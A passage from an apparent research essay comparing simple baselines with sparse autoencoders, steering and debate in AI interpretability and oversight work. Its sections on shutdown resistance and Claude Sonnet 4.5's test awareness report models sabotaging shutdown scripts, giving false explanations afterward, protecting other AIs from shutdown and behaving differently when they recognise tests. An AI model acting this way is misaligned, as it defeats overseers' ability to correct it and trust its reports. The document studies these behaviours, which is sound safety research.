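The team had predicted the opposite of the last result. They suspected that their SAEs, trained on ordinary text, lacked features specific to conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new ones from scratch on chat data did no better. They also trained a dense probe on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. It scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the original probe on the unfamiliar data and almost the same on the familiar data, so the SAEs had probably discarded information that the detector needed.

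The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets was for question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The researchers cleaned the data, which also helped the dense probe generalise, so its near-perfect score is partly due to the SAEs.

### A favourable result that shrank as the baselines improved

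Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. Some tasks were easy, such as detecting whether a phrase appears in a text, and others were hard, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

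"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" measured how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. They called this design the "quiver of arrows". Choosing on validation data matters because if researchers try many SAEs and report whichever scores best on the test data, some will win by luck, and a practitioner could not have known which to choose.

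With plenty of balanced data, validation selected the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. To look for conditions in which SAEs might help, the researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half the labels. They saw no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts. For example, a feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the prompts translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

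Kantamneni and Engels's first results had been much more favourable to SAE probes. In late 2024, after a two-week research sprint on more than 60 datasets, they published an earlier version of the work in a forum post whose title ended "Absolutely something!" SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training-set sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

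*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that most of the advantages of SAEs disappeared when Kantamneni and Engels improved the baselines or the way they chose between methods. For example, the gains on noisy data came from picking the method with the best test score, which validation data could not reliably identify in advance. They had also thought that only SAEs could reveal flaws in a dataset, such as AI-written texts ending in a full stop more often than human ones. Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly. To their surprise, this also revealed the flaws.

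The third instance concerned which words the probe uses. In the basic set-up, both kinds of probe used only the last word of a prompt, and the SAE probe won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, it won on 19.6%. When the researchers then changed the baseline to a probe that learns which words to attend to, the SAE probe's share fell to 8.7%. This may also explain why Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024. They tested one dataset and pooled the baseline's activations in a way that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

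A quick comparison with weak baselines therefore led two capable researchers to continue working on SAEs. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, and they reversed their conclusion only after a few more months and a supervisor's suggestion.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The first task was to detect a concept in a text, scored by AUROC. The second was to steer the model into mentioning the concept while it answered an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

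| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost kind of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
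| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Even counting words detected concepts better than SAE features chosen by their descriptions. But when Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the shortfall was therefore due to inaccurate descriptions, which another language model had written, rather than a lack of suitable features.

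The steering results were less favourable to simple methods. Prompting was far ahead, but the linear probe and PCA steered worse than the SAEs did. Someone whose only steering baseline was a linear probe would have concluded that SAEs were better. Wu and colleagues' new method, which learns detection and steering together from labelled data, scored 0.543 at steering. Among methods that change activations along a single direction, only this one came close to fine-tuning.

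The supervised methods were inexpensive. Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. Unlike SAEs, though, these methods need the concept to be specified in advance.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underestimated SAEs. They labelled features using tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of machine-written descriptions. They also chose a steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, so the result shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it can steer toward any concept a user might ask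 for. Their procedure also needs labelled data, which removes the main advantage SAEs had over supervised methods.

### The time the Google DeepMind team thinks it lost

In its December 2025 retrospective, Google DeepMind's team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It says its progress was "much slower than it could have been" if it had measured performance on concrete tasks instead of the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. The team had hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable, and feels it learned little about whether they could in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Those months ended around April 2024, while Nanda's talk puts the unproductive period in the first half of 2024. Both accounts suggest a loss of roughly half a year, but neither includes how many people were involved or how much of the work was useful anyway.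 Both are also recollections used to argue for a new way of working, and people often misjudge how long their own work takes.

Later experiments support the team's complaint about the measures. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, which researchers would normally consider a reasonably good reconstruction. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The researchers also trained SAEs on real activations while holding some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic measures of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features. Researchers could not easily use these scores to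 tell a fully trained SAE from one that had barely learned its features. Comparing trained SAEs with these partly random ones resembles Roger's test of CCS with untrained probes, and it needs no new labelled data.

The retrospective is weaker evidence that a probe comparison would have ended the work. Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". In the comments, Nanda gave the team's other reasons for changing direction. SAEs had failed on several other tasks, such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They had known defects, such as missing features, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Some of this evidence came from related projects. Nanda was also the senior researcher on Kantamneni's study, and Rajamanoharan worked on both that study and Google DeepMind's. The retrospective adds a case from after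 the change of direction, in which Anthropic researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and SAEs did not beat a plain steering vector.

### Discovery and the meaning of a strong baseline

All these comparisons begin with a concept that the researchers already have in mind. Many supporters of SAEs want to use them for discovery, to find things in a model that nobody thought to look for, and Nanda's team agrees that SAEs are good at this. For example, researchers using SAEs found that models internally represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and that models plan ahead in ways nobody had built in. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can only label a concept they have already thought of.

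Even a perfect SAE might do worse than a dense probe on probing tasks. A reader of the *Takeaways* post pointed out that Kantamneni and colleagues had used a single layer for every dataset, and some concepts may not have a clear direction there. Other concepts may be combinations of dozens of basic features, which a probe limited to 16 features cannot fully combine, while a dense probe can use as many weak signals as it needs. Someone replying in the thread agreed that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but added that the results made SAEs much less useful for practical tasks.

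Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, put a similar argument to Nanda. Marks thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human-understandable concepts, which is not a claim specific to SAEs. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a wide gap between SAEs and probes suggests SAEs fail to find the right concepts.

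SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. The probe that Nanda suggested found the same dataset flaws as the SAEs, though with more effort, and it might have missed a flaw that was only the second or third strongest clue. A member of the Google DeepMind team wrote that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest hypotheses better than methods that don't take a lot of resources up front. There is some evidence that SAEs find structure simpler methods miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that SAE features matched theorems written in different formal proof languages better than raw activations did, by 0.034 to 0.303, and better than comparing the text itself, by 0.152 to 0.172. But on code in seven programming languages, comparing the text worked better than SAE features every time.

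Marks distinguishes two lessons that researchers might draw when a simple baseline matches an SAE:

- The task was easier than it looked, so doing well on it was weaker evidence for SAEs in particular.
- There are fewer tasks than people thought where interpretability beats other methods, so the whole field is less important.

Marks's examples show that the right lesson depends on the baseline. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Searching the training data by meaning worked well. Because this search doesn't involve looking inside the model, Marks takes its success almost entirely as evidence for the second lesson. When a linear probe finds a flaw in a dataset, the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability method. But Marks treats a probe used purely as a classifier as an ordinary baseline from outside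 interpretability, so when it outperforms SAEs, that also counts against the field.

The two lessons would have saved different work. A team that ran a probe comparison in 2023 and drew the first lesson would have swapped SAEs for probes and steering vectors but kept its general programme. A team that drew the second would have spent less time looking inside models and more on prompting and reading outputs. Marks does not go that far, and estimates that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. Marks thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, researchers could stop a classifier from using gender by removing the SAE features that represent it, without examples labelled by gender. The simple method of deleting gendered words from the text later did well on Marks's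 own test of this too. Marks says this result lowers their confidence that the SAE technique will work on harder cases, but does not refute the argument for it.

### The four questions for SAEs

Researchers were already using linear probes on language models when SAEs became popular in 2023, so anyone who could train an SAE could have compared the two from about October 2023. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post recalled that, in a 2023 research programme, subtracting class averages had worked very well for both classification and steering. The group did not test SAEs because they were only just appearing. The comparison became easy for outside groups in 2024, when Google DeepMind released its Gemma Scope collection of SAEs. Kantamneni's, Wu's and Smith's studies all relied on that collection, so part of the team's work in 2024 made the later comparisons possible. But an early check needed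 only one SAE at one layer, and the collection covers many layers and sizes.

Training one SAE now takes little effort. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters. Training one would have taken longer in 2023, when researchers were still working out how to do it. The human effort is harder to reduce. Kantamneni and Engels covered over 60 datasets in two weeks, or about 20 person-days, but those early results were misleading. A reliable comparison took a few more months and used 113 datasets, although a team interested in only one task would not have needed that many.

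An early comparison would probably have shown SAEs losing to linear probes on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones were only slightly better at probing, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the original design would have lost by about as much in 2023, although the researchers tested modern versions of it on a 2024 model. An early loss would have been less persuasive, because Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. A probing score for each new design would have been more informative than one early comparison, because after three or four designs researchers could have seen that reconstruction was improving and usefulness was not.

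An earlier comparison with linear probes could most plausibly have prevented work on the series of SAE designs that researchers judged mainly on reconstruction and sparsity. Google DeepMind's team might have saved much of the half-year it regrets, minus a few person-weeks for the comparison. It is less clear that other researchers would have saved time, because many carried on after the negative results were public. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposed another way of training SAEs and scored them on the earlier paper's 113 datasets.

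## Two investigations that tried the simple method first

In the contrast-consistent search and SAE cases, people evaluated the simple method after most of the work was done. In two 2025 investigations, researchers used the simple method while the question was still open. Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked why some models avoid being shut down, and Anthropic researchers asked how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it did not recognise safety tests. The Google DeepMind team uses both investigations as case studies in its argument for trying simple methods first.

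### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided a shutdown

For *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and told them partway through that the computer running them would shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. One possible explanation was that models have a drive to survive.

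To investigate, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* used a similar setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked at a command line, fetched each problem by running a command called next_task, and had to submit all its answers at the end. When it fetched the third problem, a message announced that the next call to next_task would shut the machine down. Obeying therefore meant abandoning the maths. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to call next_task. Over 1,000 runs of each version, the results were as follows:

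| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clarified instruction that the shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Clarified instruction, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths | 100% |

In the 16% of warned runs where Gemini did not comply, it did things like look through the files, try to rename the shutdown script or try to remove the script's permission to run. The team read the reasoning Gemini wrote immediately after the shutdown message. Whenever it did not comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the two instructions conflicted and that it was unclear which took priority. The team rewrote the prompt to test this, and the resistance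 disappeared.

The rewritten prompt gave the shutdown precedence and also told the model to keep calling next_task, because Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. The strict scoring rule counted those runs as resistance, so some of the improvement came from clearing up a harmless misunderstanding. Gemini's reasoning also contained a second explanation, that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The team used a language model to classify the reasoning, which raised this possibility in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning and 33% of those without.

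The team then tried the rewritten prompts on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and saw no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. This was a useful test because the team had developed the prompts only on Gemini. Zero failures in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and the team acknowledged that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified setting.

Google DeepMind explained why it ended the investigation: "We then stopped because it worked." The team was investigating whether behaviour that looked misaligned had a benign explanation, and thought it did for Gemini in this setting.

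### What the longer investigation would have cost

The team says white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, were "expensive" to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no figure in money or hours. It also calls its own investigation "brief" without saying how long it took. The nearest thing to a stated time comes from a different project, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, which describes an attempt to replicate Palisade's setup in a one-week sprint.

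A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that researchers could investigate the model's internals by finding a direction in the activations that represents avoiding shutdown, then checking whether it becomes stronger under particular prompts. They would need contrasting prompts to find the direction, and a way to check that it represented avoiding shutdown and not, for example, finishing a task. Even then, they would probably still have wanted to use the simple method of changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. Trying that first therefore saved all the effort of the internal work, though nobody has estimated how much that would have been.

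It is also unclear whether the norm of trying the simple method first caused the saving. Reading what a model wrote just before it misbehaved is an obvious first step, and many researchers would take it without the norm. The Google DeepMind team does not say that anyone had proposed starting this project by studying the model's internals.

The simple method was also quick because the team could read Gemini's reasoning. Schlatter and colleagues could not read o3's, because OpenAI does not show users its models' full reasoning. They asked the models to explain their actions afterwards, and some of the explanations were false. One explanation was that the model had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite. Palisade ran over a hundred experiments with different prompts, models and settings and still couldn't say why the models overrode the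 shutdown.

### Whether the answer held for other models

Palisade published its follow-up experiments while Google DeepMind was preparing its post. Schlatter and colleagues had also written clearer prompts, one of which told the model that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". These prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

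Three of Palisade's other findings are awkward for the idea that ambiguity explains everything:

- Models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the part of the input that is supposed to have more authority.
- They also resisted substantially more often when the prompt warned that they would never run again.
- Harder maths problems made almost no difference, although Gemini's reasoning had remarked on how easy the problems were.

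Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own setting and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The team took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording. It also conceded that neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation, which this setting is too noisy to measure.

A commenter on Palisade's post provided some independent support. The commenter suspected that the models were acting as if an automatic grader would score the whole task, as happens in much of their training, and rewrote the prompt so that allowing the shutdown would earn the points. o3 and o4-mini then avoided shutdown in 0 of 100 runs each, and codex-mini in 1 of 100. When the prompt also warned that the model would never run again, no model's rate exceeded 2 in 100. The commenter had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result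 is the best test of it.

The explanation does not cover some later cases. According to Google DeepMind's December 2025 post, Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The team speculated that coding models may treat a script that can be disabled as a puzzle to solve, but it could not investigate because the models are closed. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers experiments in which newer models, including Gemini 3, resisted the shutdown of other AI systems even though the prompts did not stress finishing a task.

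These cases limit what the quick answer established, but they don't mean that stopping was a mistake. A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals would not have explained the Codex models, and the experiments on protecting other AIs tested later models in a different situation.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the experiment still showed a model working out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal and acting on that reasoning. An explicit instruction can outweigh the reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every harmful step that might help a model reach its goals. A member of the team replied that a goal the prompt supplies differs in an important way from one the model carries between situations. The first kind is much easier to control if a sentence in the system prompt can reliably give shutdown priority. They disagreed about whether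 that kind of control will last as models take on longer tasks. Reading the reasoning or rewriting the prompt couldn't settle this, and an internal study of one maths setting probably couldn't either.

### Removing test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5

The second investigation was part of Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in autumn 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test with 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers could not tell whether the model had become better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

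They tried to make the model treat the scenarios as real by steering. To build a steering vector, they ran the model on two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each. The vector is the difference:

v = φ(fictional) − φ(real)

While the model answered a test prompt, the researchers replaced the activation x at every token with x − αv, where α sets the strength. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. They adjusted α by hand.

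They made four vectors of this kind. They also took ten features from an SAE they had trained during the audit. Four of these represented things like fake or fictional content and had grown stronger during training. They found the other six in various ways, including by looking for features with directions similar to the prompt-pair vectors. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features.

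All the chosen vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Misbehaviour rose to 1–5% for many of them and to at most 8–9%, but stayed at zero for others. The random features caused no misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind summarises the result as a misalignment rate of about 8%, and says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts. In a talk, Nanda called the technique "incredibly stupid" and praised the work as an example of interpretability having an impact. The system card supports a weaker conclusion. Its text gives the maximum rate without saying which vector produced it. With 100 scenarios, a difference between five and eight misaligned actions could easily be chance. The researchers also scaled the SAE features and the prompt-pair vectors in different ways, so the comparison was not controlled.

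In a second experiment, another AI model set up longer scenarios and rated how concerning Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was. At least two vectors, one an SAE feature and the other made from a pair of prompts, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The safest reading is that the simple vectors did about as well as SAE features, which is some evidence for the matching claim.

The researchers used both methods, so this is not evidence that the simple one saved Anthropic work on this audit. They had already trained the SAE, compared the model's features at two stages of training and labelled the ones that changed. They made test awareness their main focus partly because of that comparison and partly because the model mentioned tests more often as training went on. If they had skipped the SAE and started with the four prompt pairs, they might have reached a similar result sooner, or they might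 have investigated something else. The idea for the steering project does not require an SAE. According to Google DeepMind's account of how Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic works, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was deployed.

Anthropic doesn't report hours or costs for either method. The four prompt pairs are a few sentences each, so most of the work for both kinds of vector would have gone into adjusting the strength and reading the results. Google DeepMind contrasts the simple vector with the "enormous research effort" the field has put into SAEs, but most of that effort came before the audit and served other purposes.

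In this part of the system card, the researchers do not report trying two still simpler methods: telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was real, and fine-tuning it to ignore signs of a test. Google DeepMind argues that fine-tuning or better data is often enough, but that realistic test data is very hard to make because models can recognise text written by other models. This is a reason to expect steering to work better than improving the data, but it is not a direct comparison of the two.

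### Whether steering kept working

There is good evidence that steering can work when researchers know what behaviour it should uncover. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to write Python code with type hints, which are optional labels for kinds of data, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model behave during evaluation as it did in deployment. But nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if the scenarios had been real.

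The extra misbehaviour might also be a side effect of disturbing the model. Anthropic used random SAE features as controls to rule this out, and the financial crimes test gives some reassurance because steering never produced misbehaviour there. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights, and got a different result. According to gentic.news, vectors from unrelated pairs of prompts changed the model's behaviour in a blackmail scenario as much as vectors designed to capture test awareness. Researchers may therefore have to build and compare many control vectors before they can trust the simple method, which takes longer than the single subtraction.

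Later Claude models responded less to steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, where steering with vectors from prompt pairs and SAE features reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua suspects that Anthropic's training changes had made the model rely less on spotting tests as a reminder to behave well. If so, the small effect would be good news about the model and weak evidence about the method. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that steering the model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic also experimented on Opus 4.6 with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, so it kept using elaborate tools after simple vectors succeeded on Sonnet 4.5.

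A more elaborate method has since beaten a steering vector on a closely related task. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares the two on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. The steering vector, an average over 16 prompt pairs, reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test only from 14% to 11%, while refusals fell from 31% to 23%. Changing selected neurons reduced mentions of testing far more, at a similar refusal rate. Google DeepMind had expected that there were better methods than steering and argued that researchers would find them by testing candidates on concrete tasks. Starting with a neuron-level method on Sonnet 4.5 might have taken longer and produced a clearer answer, but nobody has tested that.

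### The two-week limit and the projects it ended

Google DeepMind combines the simple-first norm with a limit on how long researchers explore a direction that isn't producing results. The team sets the limit in advance and aims for two weeks. Until then, researchers can follow their curiosity, but every few days they should ask what the main idea is and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. At the end, they look for a proxy task that shows their insight is real, which can be as modest as correctly predicting what some intervention will do.

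If they can't find one, the team advises trying another approach or moving to a different project. Researchers who want to continue anyway should set only one fixed extension, since otherwise they "can waste many months". In practice, the team is happy for people to treat the rule as a two-week check-in, after which they may carry on if they see progress or still have ideas, as long as they decide deliberately. It also accepts longer periods for work with slow feedback, such as designing new model architectures.

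Lindsey's group does not rely on such limits, and Google DeepMind thinks the group's early access to new models helps justify that. A strict limit of two weeks plus an equal extension would have ended at about four weeks, so it might have stopped the group's search for the "Assistant" character, which took a month or two.

The limit also reduces how much work the simple-first norm can save. If the team had started the shutdown study with white-box methods and found nothing, it would have reviewed the project after two weeks, under its own rule, and probably switched to reading the reasoning then. Reading the reasoning first would therefore have saved roughly two weeks per person, minus the short time the reading took. A team without a time limit could lose much more, so the same check could save it more work.

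The team says its two-week limit works, but neither its December 2025 post nor Nanda's talk lists or counts the projects the limit ended. The worked examples in the post all led to a result. In one, researchers tried several methods and datasets that failed before finding a way to stop a model from learning a misleading cue in its training data. The team does not say how long each attempt lasted. The largest line of work it reports scaling back is SAE research, and the two-week limit did not prompt that decision. Nanda says most possible research directions are not fruitful and that researchers need something to help them "fail fast", but he does not say how many projects failed or how fast.

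## When a quick check would have stopped useful work

A team that fails fast, as Nanda recommends, can drop a project that would have succeeded. Evidence of this is scarce because people rarely write about work they abandoned after a bad first two weeks. The best substitute is research that continued despite a discouraging start, since it gives some idea of what a stricter team would have lost. Research on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, seems to be an example.

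### How debate could help a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue about the answer to a question while a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. They wanted a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, who can reward falsehoods they fail to detect. In a debate, each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

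Most experiments test only whether a debate helps the judge, without training any model. Experimenters take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters argue for one or more rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer. The debaters also need some advantage over the judge, so experimenters often let only the debaters read the text that the question is about.

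The judge's accuracy means little without a comparison. Some studies compare it with the accuracy of a judge who gets no help, and others with accuracy under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer picked at random and so is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst case of training on human ratings, where a model argues persuasively for whatever answer it has given.

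### Two negative results in 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a debate with only opening statements, all written by people. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers, each with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers answered the questions, with 90 seconds for each and the whole story on the screen.

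Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Quotations without arguments also did best on the other questions. The simple baseline matched the more elaborate method, so a team that strictly applied the simple-first norm might have kept the quotations and dropped the debate.

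Parrish and colleagues called their result "not strong evidence against" the general idea. They suspected that debaters needed to answer each other, so they tested that next. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired writers to attack the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and now allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

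### The results after researchers hid the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used the same dataset but did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most debaters were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They started out close to 50–50 in 91% of the debates, so nearly everything they learned came from the debaters.

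Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a human consultant. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a positive result with AI debaters. This study also hid the stories from the judges and let debaters use quotations that a tool had checked. For each turn, the debating model generated 16 candidate arguments and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

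| Study | Who argued | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | 90 seconds | 73.3% | not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | not tested | 74% | 84% |
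| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

All the judges in the table are human. In the "no arguments" column, the judges in Parrish et al. had the story and the quotations, while those in Khan et al. had neither.

### What differed between the early and later tests

Michael and colleagues listed three differences that might explain why debate worked for them. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions and had no access to the story, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

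Later experiments count against two of these explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could take part in the debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained to debate. The number of rounds may still matter when people debate, since Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong.

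The most likely remaining explanation is that the story was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat an unaided judge only on the tasks where the judge could not see the article. Judges who could read the article did best. Where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

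The 2022 results were therefore probably right that arguments about a source add little when judges can read it. But the results were a poor guide to the situations debate is meant for, in which the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

The comparison also became easier for debate to win. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a judge who had the same quotations, while Michael and colleagues compared it only with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is likely a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Adding a second consultant who argues for the other answer removes much of debate's lead. In the 2024 work on models trained to debate, judges answered 65.7% of hard questions correctly with debate, 56.7% with one consultant and 62.0% with two. On easy questions, debate and two consultants were nearly equal, at 82.5% and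 82.2%.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

The newest results are still mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic puzzles without hiding anything from the judge. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and had no effect in the other two.

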